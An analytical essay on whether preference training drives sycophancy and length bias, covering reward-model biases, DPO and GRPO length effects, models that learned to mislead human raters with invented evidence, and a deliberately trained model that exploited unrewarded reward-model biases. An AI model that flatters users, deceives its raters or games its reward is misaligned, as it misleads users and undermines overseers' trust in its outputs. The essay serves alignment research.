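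Huang and Cai's study is much larger, covering 741 saved copies of models from 30 lines of development. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had a user disagree. In most lines, models already gave in before post-training, which typically raised or lowered the rate by about 11 points. Their base models may have given in more than Yao's because the models hadn't produced the first verdict themselves. But a finished model's own post-training largely determined which questions it gave in on most. For one Tülu 3 model, Huang and Cai could predict these questions well from its preference-training stage but poorly from another model built on the same base. So even where preference training barely changes the average rate, it can affect which users a model misleads.

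### Text written by earlier assistants

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and text collected since then contains many conversations with it and its successors. If preference training made those assistants sycophantic, a new base model can learn from their answers that assistants agree with users. The new model would then be sycophantic before its own preference training, but the original cause would still be the preferences of the earlier assistants' raters.

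Supervised fine-tuning could cause the drift more directly. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data for their three models came from leading commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training. They cannot trace this influence because the commercial models' training recipes are secret. Huang and Cai found that a user's disagreement raised OLMo 3's chance of abandoning a verdict by 24 percentage points at one stage of training and by 59 points within the next 2,000 steps, just as instruction data entered the mix. This is consistent with the model inheriting sycophancy from earlier assistants, but instruction data could also teach a model to comply even if no sycophantic model produced it.

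Inheritance can't explain the early results from Anthropic and Google, whose models predate ChatGPT. In recent models, it makes the effect of raters hard to see. In the earlier example, raters with a 55% preference for agreement raised a model from 10% agreement to 45% at τ = 0.1. The same raters would raise a model that started at 90% to 98.5%. A researcher looking for a large jump would find one only in the first model, although the raters and the optimisation were identical.

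### Reward models that exaggerate

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how reward models and people respond to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions contained artifacts of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

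The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, who on average slightly disliked these features.

The rate at which reward models conflict with majorities of people overstates the problem. Suppose each person prefers a list to prose with 60% probability on every question. A reward model that has learned this perfectly will always score the list higher, but a majority of three people will choose it only 65% of the time, so the two will conflict on 35% of pairs. An accurate reward model should still agree with the majority more than half the time, because it always scores the more popular option higher. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models conflicted with people more than half the time, which can't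 be explained by their having learned people's preferences accurately. The preference for jargon seems to come from the training data, where the answer with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time when only one of the two used it.

Flattery was an exception, since the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, or slightly less. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked commercial language models to judge the same pairs, the models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that people don't share. The flattery in these pairs was crude, with lines praising the user's "insightful question", and people may be more receptive to subtler flattery.

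Exaggeration by reward models is a stronger rival explanation for length bias than for sycophancy. Bharadwaj's reward models scored the padded answer higher 60.1% of the time, and Singhal and colleagues found that theirs made confident predictions mainly when they scored the longer answer higher.

### Length effects inside the training algorithm

DPO trains on the difference in implicit reward between the chosen answer, y₊, and the rejected one, y₋. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so this difference is

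$$\tau\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_+|}\ln\frac{\pi(y_{+,t})}{\pi_0(y_{+,t})}\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y_-|}\ln\frac{\pi(y_{-,t})}{\pi_0(y_{-,t})}\right]$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The same small change per token has a larger effect on a longer answer. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training shifts the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in the desired direction. The chosen answer contributes 3 to the bracket and the rejected one contributes 1, so most of the progress comes from making the long answer more probable. If the lengths are swapped, most of it comes from making the long answer less probable.

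*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* argues that these two cases don't cancel, because making a long chosen answer more probable affects how long the model's answers are, while making a rejected answer less probable may not. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) examined DPO's loss on 1,000 pairs and likewise concluded that training prioritizes pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) instead counts the same number of tokens from each answer, and reports much less verbose models.

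DPO is right to sum the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, because the total is the log-probability of the whole answer. With unlimited data and complete training, DPO would reach the same optimum as reinforcement learning, so any extra length must come from limited data or incomplete training. Park and colleagues attribute DPO's length growth to answers unlike those in the training data, where the implicit reward is unreliable.

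The length-desensitised version of DPO gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, since its answers were 10–40% shorter than ordinary DPO's. If ordinary DPO had doubled the length of a model's answers, cuts of that size would undo between a fifth and four fifths of the growth. This probably overestimates the algorithm's own share, because the correction also weakens any real preference the raters had for length.

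GRPO has a different problem. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward, rᵢ, with the group's average. It then spreads the result over the answer's tokens. Leaving out a constant that the whole group shares, the push on each token of answer i is proportional to

$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{|y_i|}$$

If half the answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each token of a wrong 100-token answer receives a push of −0.005, compared with −0.00125 for each token of a wrong 400-token answer. Training therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token, and it reinforces short right answers most strongly per token.

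*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) suggests that dividing by answer length may explain some of the steady growth in answer length during the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Others had taken that growth as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. The paper also found that many open implementations of PPO divide by length in a similar way. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some experimental support, since a simplified method trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small model's wrong answers under GRPO tended to be longer than its right ones, though this could also be because hard questions produce answers that are both long and wrong.

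Dividing by length may have little net effect. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly cancel out in GRPO. In a related algorithm, GSPO, right answers have the larger effect and the model's answers get shorter. The same formula applies when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, so dividing by length could have altered some of the PPO results on length. It can't explain the strong correlation between reward and length among the answers Singhal and colleagues sampled before optimisation. None of this arithmetic favours agreement either, except where agreeing changes the length of an answer.

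### Habits passed on by teacher models

Preference pairs often contain answers written by other models. In about half the pairs in OLMo 3's preference data, Qwen3-32B always wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B always wrote the rejected one. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked between answers from a pool of 23 models. The rise in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured therefore happened without people choosing between the answers.

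The text of the answers doesn't show an obvious preference for sycophancy either. A language model judged that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a position the user had taken. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. The dataset had only 11 examples of a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't back down from a correct answer in any of them.

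But when challenged, the larger Qwen teacher gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio between the first model's probability of writing a given answer and the second's. Training on that reward pulls the student towards the first model's habits in general, so if that model backs down more often, the student may learn to do so without seeing an example.

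Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of the same starting model with different pairs of teachers. The log of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. A student trained on only the Qwen pairs gave up correct answers 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%, compared with 12% for the starting model. Training a student simply to imitate the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between teachers matters.

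This explains most of what happened to OLMo 3 in preference training. The official Tülu 3 model, trained on pairs that GPT judged and that came from a wider pool of models, became slightly less sycophantic at that stage on the same test. But retraining it on pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled its sycophancy rate. The stage-by-stage results for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are therefore weak evidence about human raters, whether they show sycophancy rising or falling.

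The same thing could happen with human raters who make no mistakes. Suppose they compare a strong model's answers with a weak model's and correctly choose the strong model's nearly every time. Stronger models are often more sycophantic, so a model trained on those choices could become sycophantic even though no rater preferred a sycophantic answer. Nobody has shown how much this contributes to sycophancy in models trained on people's choices. The effect is most likely where the two answers usually come from different models, as in Chatbot Arena.

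### What a clean test would need

To measure the effect of raters alone, an experimenter would start several training runs from the same model, with the same algorithm and questions, and vary only the raters' bias. Simulated raters would compare pairs of answers that came from the starting model and were about equally long. In some pairs, one answer would endorse a user's false belief and the other would correct it. The raters would prefer the endorsement 50%, 52%, 55% or 60% of the time, depending on the run.

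The run at 50% is the control, so any change in sycophancy there must come from something other than a preference for agreement. In the other runs, the experimenter would first check whether the fitted reward gaps match the expected 0.08, 0.20 and 0.41. Larger gaps would mean the reward model overestimates the raters' preference for agreement. Repeating each run at several values of τ would show whether the log-odds of agreement rise by δ/τ relative to the control, as the theory predicts.

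Two more training runs could directly test the argument that accurate raters prevent gaming. In the first, raters would choose the endorsement in 55% of the pairs with a false belief and never err elsewhere. If those pairs make up 3.6% of the data, the overall error rate is about 2%. In the second run, raters would also err 2% of the time, but at random across all pairs. Since the two groups would be equally accurate, a difference between the resulting models would come from the pattern of the raters' errors.

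None of the experiments described so far does all of this. Blank and colleagues come close. They used one starting model, one algorithm and a measured range of inputs, but they varied the teachers. Shapira and colleagues tested several ways of introducing a user's bias into the prompt, but used existing reward models unchanged. Williams and colleagues varied the share of simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour, down to 2%, but those users were easy to recognise and strongly preferred harmful answers, unlike raters who all share a slight bias. Blank's team trained 15 students with 7 billion parameters each, so a university group should be able to run an experiment of the size needed here.

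## Whether the drift refutes the claim about accurate raters

The claim that a model gains almost nothing by gaming raters who are usually right has at least three readings. The first is that a small incentive has a small effect on behaviour. The second is that raters who make few mistakes overall will produce a model that rarely games them. The third, and most modest, is that training suppresses gaming wherever raters reliably prefer the truth. The drift described so far counts strongly against the first reading and partly against the second, but it does not refute the third.

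### Small incentives

Suppose a developer wants raters' preference for agreement to change a model's odds of agreeing by no more than 10%. Optimisation multiplies those odds by e^(δ/τ), so the reward gap δ has to stay below τ × ln 1.1. At τ = 0.1 that limit is 0.0095, which means raters can pick the agreeing answer at most 50.24% of the time. The lowest win rate in the real datasets was 52.5%, for agreement in Community Alignment. The developer would also struggle to confirm that raters met this standard, because distinguishing a gap of 0.0095 from zero would take about 176,000 comparisons between agreeing and disagreeing answers.

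The developer could instead raise τ. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, τ would have to exceed 2.1 to keep the odds of agreeing from rising by more than 10%. A penalty that heavy would also prevent most of the improvement that training is meant to produce, because the same coefficient controls both effects. Suppose raters prefer clear answers to muddled ones 90% of the time, and the starting model writes clearly in 10% of its answers. At τ = 2.1, training raises that share only to 24%. At τ = 0.1, the model would almost always write clearly, but its odds of agreeing would rise more than sevenfold.

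A small incentive therefore has a small effect only when it is small compared with the KL coefficient τ, which was 0.04 in Singhal and colleagues' main length experiments. Their results are consistent with this, but their reward models also exaggerated the raters' preference for length, so the case against this version of the claim rests more on the mathematics than on the experiments.

### Few mistakes overall

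Imagine 100 comparisons, each between a truthful answer and a flattering falsehood. In 95 of them, raters always pick the truth. In the other five, the user holds a misconception that many raters share, and raters pick the falsehood 60% of the time. Their overall error rate is 3%.

Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 10% of its answers to questions like those five, and never elsewhere. At τ = 0.1, training raises that share to 86%. Across all questions, flattery rises only from 0.5% to about 4% of answers. A developer who read a random sample of answers would therefore find nearly all of them truthful, even though the model would usually confirm those misconceptions to users who hold them.

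Changing the pattern of mistakes shows how little the overall error rate reveals:

| When raters pick the falsehood | Overall error rate | Flattery on the five questions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time on the five questions, never elsewhere | 3% | 86% |
| 50% of the time on the five questions, never elsewhere | 2.5% | 10% |
| 40% of the time on the five questions, never elsewhere | 2% | 0.2% |
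| 45% of the time on every question | 45% | 1.5% |

Raters who are wrong nearly half the time produce a more truthful model than raters who are wrong 3% of the time. Lowering the error rate from 3% to 2% almost eliminates the model's flattery, but only because the raters improve on the five questions where they had favoured flattering answers.

These figures assume that the reward model can distinguish the five questions from the rest. If it could learn only one score for flattery across all questions, it would mark down flattering falsehoods everywhere, because they lose 97 times in 100. In this example, a reward model too crude to learn the exception would therefore be safer than one that could. Real exceptions can be easy to recognise. For instance, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most when the user made a moral or personal claim that was wrong.

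The example also partly supports the claim. Since raters judge the other 95 questions perfectly, flattery can never exceed 5% of all answers, however hard the developer optimises. A low error rate therefore limits the total amount of gaming, as long as two conditions hold. First, people have to ask the same mix of questions in use as in training, which they won't if the model becomes popular for advice about quarrels. Second, raters have to judge the trained model's answers as well as they judged the starting model's, even though training has changed the answers they see.

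### Reliable preference for the truth

If raters prefer the truth 60% of the time on some kind of question, then by the same formula, training at τ = 0.1 divides the odds of flattery by 58. This is consistent with the experiments, in which best-of-N made answers less sycophantic on prompts where corrections received higher reward. Raters can be far from perfect as long as they consistently prefer the truth, even to the most skilful flattery the model can write, and the model is capable of giving a truthful answer.

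Random mistakes don't upset this. Suppose raters would pick answer A with probability P, but in a share q of comparisons they slip and pick the answer they would otherwise have turned down. The probability that they pick A becomes

$$P' = (1-q)P + q(1-P), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P' - \tfrac12 = (1-2q)\left(P-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as they slip less than half the time, P′ is on the same side of 50% as P. Slips pull every preference towards an even split but can't reverse one, and where raters had no preference they don't create one. (In a finite dataset, chance will still leave a small gap in one direction or the other, which shrinks as the dataset grows.)

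Slips weaken harmful preferences as well as useful ones. If the raters with the 3% error rate also slipped in 20% of comparisons, they would pick the falsehood 56% of the time on the five questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Their overall error rate would be about 22%, and training at τ = 0.1 would raise flattery on the five questions to 55%. A developer who then trained the raters to stop slipping would cut the error rate back to 3% but raise flattery to 86%, unless the developer also raised τ.

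### What label noise shows about biased ratings

Zack Davis contrasts these views in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an optimist named Simplicia and a pessimist named Doomimir. Simplicia points to evidence that neural networks learn well even when many of their training labels are wrong. She asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance rather than everyone's death.

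In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added many more with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised more than 90% of handwritten digits. In a second test they used 20 noisy labels for every correct one and skewed the noise towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy fell little until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. With more noise, a network did need more correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 when there were ten noisy labels for each and 10,000 when there were fifty.

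With 20 evenly spread noisy labels for each correct one, about 14% of the labels on images of a given digit are right, and each of the nine wrong labels accounts for about 10%. The network still learns the truth because the right label is always the most common. This strongly supports the claim that training follows raters wherever they reliably prefer the truth. It doesn't support the claim that few mistakes mean little gaming, because the raters with a 3% error rate don't meet that condition on five of their questions, where they favor the falsehood more often than the truth.

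Rolnick and colleagues also let the noise depend on which digit an image showed, but not on the image itself, and they assumed the noise was random, not adversarial. Labellers who call every seven with a crossbar a one would be a closer match for systematic error. If crossed sevens make up 1% of the images, the labels are 99% accurate, and a network trained on them will learn to call crossed sevens ones.

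That network would still classify 99% of the images correctly, so the loss would be small, as Simplicia expects. But the comparison with language models fails because a language model in preference training writes the answers it is scored on, while a digit classifier has no influence over which images it receives. The equivalent would be a network that could redraw the digits and scored higher for drawing crossbars.

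The standard reply to Simplicia comes from Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore includes the errors, so a system that learns to predict the ratings well will learn the errors too. He adds that perfectly maximising the rewards people assign would kill them.

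The evidence on sycophancy and length supports the part about learning errors. "Raters like agreement" is a very compact description, and reward models do learn it. But the experiments provide very little evidence about perfect maximisation, because even the strongest optimisation in them fell far short of it. Doubling the length of answers is much less extreme than harming raters to secure their approval.

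### How good an approximation has to be

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, to explain Yudkowsky's point. Tyre grants that a reward model trained on human ratings will be wrong in places, and that we would lose something there. He doesn't see why being a little off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic.

Wentworth agrees that being a little off is fine. But he says that the reward model must be "approximately-correct everywhere", and he thinks human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations. The mathematics supports his condition. Let v(y) be the true value of an answer and r(y) its reward, and suppose the two never differ by more than C. If ŷ is the answer with the highest reward and y* is the answer with the highest true value, then

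$$v(\hat y)\;\ge\; r(\hat y)-C\;\ge\; r(y^*)-C\;\ge\; v(y^*)-2C$$

The chosen answer is at most 2C worse than the best one available, however hard the developer optimises. The same limit applies to training with a KL penalty if one counts the penalty as part of the value.

This gives the optimists a better defence than the original argument did, because a large change in behaviour can do little harm when the answers it favours are nearly as good as the ones they replace. Suppose a reward model overvalues agreement by 0.2 and is right about everything else. Training may produce a model that agrees nine times in ten, but each answer loses at most 0.2 in true value.

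The reward can be far off even when the win rate is near 50%. If well-informed judges would choose a correction over a flattering falsehood 95% of the time, the falsehood's true gap is −2.94. Raters who choose the falsehood 60% of the time give it a gap of +0.41, so the reward is off by about 3.4.

The size of the error from length bias depends on how much longer training makes the model's answers. In the earlier example, each extra token added 0.004 to the reward. Between two ordinary answers that differ by 50 tokens, that adds only 0.2, which hardly matters. Over 200 tokens it adds 0.8, and the error keeps growing if the reward model keeps rewarding length. The reward is approximately correct for the pairs raters compared and becomes less accurate as training moves the model away from them. This fits Wentworth's view that optimising an imperfect measure causes trouble because of how the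 measure generalises, not because it is approximate.

Tyre is not convinced by that distinction and gives an example from his own life. At 20 he decided to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards lighter, faster books. Those books were neither strange nor unforeseen, so it seems odd to say the measure failed to generalise. Most sycophancy looks more like Tyre's reading habit than like the disasters Wentworth has in mind, because flattering answers are common in ordinary text and raters had seen plenty of them.

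Tyre and Wentworth disagree less about what "everywhere" has to cover. Tyre says that some situations are so unlikely that it doesn't matter how the reward model scores them. Wentworth allows that an approximation can also be badly wrong about outcomes that have very low value under both the approximation and the true objective. But Tyre accepts that a powerful AI would reach situations nobody can predict, so in practice the reward would have to be about right almost everywhere. Sycophancy shows that human ratings sometimes fail that standard in familiar situations, but it can't settle whether they meet it in unfamiliar ones.

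### Whether a preference for agreement is a mistake

A defender of the claim that accurate raters prevent gaming can deny that raters who favour agreement are making errors. A rater asked to choose the answer she likes better makes no mistake by choosing flattery, so the resulting model can't count against a claim about what happens when raters rarely make mistakes.

This argument is logically valid, but it removes most of the claim's interest, because people hoped that accurate raters would prevent flattery. If "accurate" means only that raters faithfully report what they enjoy, perfectly accurate raters can produce a thoroughly sycophantic model.

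A preference between two answers also doesn't show what kind of model people want. Someone who picks the kinder of two replies 55% of the time doesn't necessarily want a model that is kind 90% of the time. HH did well in OpenAI's A/B tests, yet users complained about its flattery within days of release. The people who complained may not have been the ones who liked it in the tests, but a developer still can't determine from pairwise choices how much a model should agree with its users.

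The defence is stronger for length and comfort, where raters may have good reasons for their choices, than for facts. If a user has a false belief about vaccines, an answer that agrees with it is wrong even if the rater prefers it.

### Whether developers can see and correct the drift

Davis takes some comfort that researchers can study these failures while models are still too weak to do great harm. Both cases provide evidence for this. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. Developers have worked so hard on length bias that some recent reward models penalise useful length. If gaming tends to show up early and in public, raters don't have to prevent it by themselves.

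Wentworth objects that trial and error works badly on this kind of problem because it requires someone to notice the failure. In one of his examples, raters don't have time to check citations in depth, but detailed citations make an answer sound good, so training teaches the model to invent them. In another, raters, developers and most experts share a false belief. Training would reward the model for repeating it, and everyone involved would count the result as an improvement.

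He makes a related criticism of an experiment that Davis cites, in which Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise text under weaker and weaker KL penalties. People's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. The fall shows that the reward model no longer matched the raters' preferences. But the experiment used human preference as the measure of success, so it couldn't have detected a mistake that the raters shared.

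Sycophancy and length bias are a favourable sample of rater errors because researchers can measure both without knowing more about the subject than the raters do. Success in correcting them is encouraging evidence that similar biases can be corrected, but much weaker evidence about errors that only a better-informed judge could find.

### Behaviour that the starting model almost never shows

The KL penalty gives defenders a more technical reply. Optimisation multiplies the odds of something the starting model already does, and 55 times almost nothing is still almost nothing. Suppose the starting model tries to bribe its rater in one answer in a billion, and raters prefer the bribe 55% of the time. At τ = 0.05, training raises the rate to about one in 18 million. Davis argues along these lines that sycophancy is a short step from the starting model, whereas threats or bribes would be a long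 one. (Ordinary web text does contain many threats and promises, so the step may be shorter than it sounds.)

This reply is right about slight preferences in a single round of training, but developers often train in several rounds. If each round starts from the previous round's model and measures the penalty from there, the multipliers compound:

| Rounds of training | Share of answers with the behaviour |
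|---|---|
| 0 | One in a billion |
| 1 | One in 18 million |
| 3 | About one in 6,000 |
| 5 | About a third |
| 6 | 97% |

Five rounds at τ = 0.05 have the same effect as one round at τ = 0.01, so a weak enough penalty removes the protection as surely as repeated rounds do.

The protection from a heavy penalty also depends on the preference being slight. If raters chose the rare answer 90% of the time, its odds would rise by a factor of 9¹⁰ at τ = 0.1, or about 3.5 billion. Behaviour that began in one in a billion answers would then appear in 78% of them.

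In practice, sampling may protect a model more than the penalty does. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model writes during training, and a run with a few million answers would probably never include a one-in-a-billion behaviour. The formulas for the optimum don't account for this limit. Sampling stops helping if training on something else makes the behaviour more common, or if the model can infer what would earn reward without first producing it by chance.

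Developers can also stop RLHF early. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in a passage quoted by Willison (2024) that one can't run RLHF for too long because the model quickly learns to game the reward model, a problem known as over-optimisation. Stopping early also limits tricks that work on people, but developers get less warning of when to stop because raters keep approving of the responses.

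### Models that mislead their raters

Training a model on human preferences may also make raters less accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after this training. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program.

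They trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose those tests because their raters tended to write tests about as simple. In all three cases, people approved of the trained model's output more often, but the output was barely more correct, if at all.

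| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of outputs people misjudged | Share of wrong outputs people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

If these results are typical, they undermine an early step in the argument from accuracy, which is to fix the raters' error rate at 2% before working out how much a model could gain from it. Wen and colleagues found that the error rate rises as training favours outputs that people misjudge. The trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and avoided the common errors people check for.

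But these raters were inaccurate from the start. They misjudged about 40% of answers to questions with two options, where guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The study therefore tests what happens under poor supervision, and a model whose raters start out right 98% of the time might behave differently.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that both the model and the reward models usually lacked the information needed to find the correct answer. While trying to extend the study, they found that its code cut each story to its first few hundred tokens during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the time, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. Training could therefore improve little besides persuasiveness. In their replication,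 the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version but gave both the model and the reward model the full story. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. When they hid the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement.

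The critique is convincing about the question-answering results, which should carry little weight as evidence about ordinary preference training. But its evidence is narrower than its title suggests. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups and used no human raters. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and they didn't measure whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before. When they hid the story again, they reported that reward hacking had disappeared, meaning that reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. That definition excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance, which is the kind of case the original study was about.

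The programming results are more credible. The critics estimate that training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the reward came from running the programs, so it depended partly on whether they worked. Nobody in this exchange reran that experiment with the faults corrected.

The original researchers told the critics that they had limited the reward models' information by design, since people with little time can't check a long text either. That is reasonable to study, but it changes what the results mean. Together, the two versions support the most modest form of the claim. Training made the model more truthful when the reward could distinguish true answers from false ones, and more persuasive when it couldn't. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive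 to mislead people, but they question how often standard training with paid raters leads models to do so.

### Whether exploiting small errors generalises

So far, each bias has produced its own drift. But a model trained on many small rater errors might learn the general rule behind them, which is to do whatever scores well. That would be more serious, because the model could then exploit errors that training had never rewarded, and rare behaviour going unsampled would no longer protect against this.

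Wentworth expects something like this drift. He thinks training will favour a system that pursues high ratings, because it gets more reward whenever those ratings differ from what people really want. Tyre replies that early in training a model doesn't know in detail how people rate it. A simpler rule, such as not hurting people, is easier to learn and might already have shaped the model by the time it understands its raters. Tyre admits that this hope requires the model to generalise enough to extend the rule to new kinds of harm, but not so much that it works out the rating process.

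Anthropic has built a model that does generalise in the way Wentworth fears. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, wanted a model with a known hidden flaw so that teams of investigators could practise finding it. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, or to answers that don't tell the user to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and research abstracts that presented these biases as fact. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases.

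The resulting model also exploited the five biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting. When a prompt included a news article about a newly discovered reward-model bias for code blocks, the model sometimes added a pointless code block to its answer to an unrelated question. It did this less often when the article attributed a bias to some other group, such as mathematicians, so it wasn't merely copying the preference it had just read about. Marks and colleagues got similar results with different sets of five held-out biases.

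This shows that a model of this kind, at least, can learn the general rule, but it shows very little about how likely ordinary training is to teach it. The researchers told the model what the biases were, in documents written for the purpose, and then rewarded it for exploiting dozens of unrelated ones. When they left out the documents, the model showed far less of this behaviour. Raters who slightly prefer agreement provide neither a list of biases nor practice at exploiting many different ones, and a model can respond to them by learning nothing more general than to agree.

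Real models have a partial version of such a list, however. Their pretraining text likely includes published research on length bias and sycophancy, which describes what reward models overvalue about as plainly as the invented documents did. Marks and colleagues' experiment doesn't test whether a model that has read such research would connect it to its own training when that training rewards only a few slight, genuine biases.
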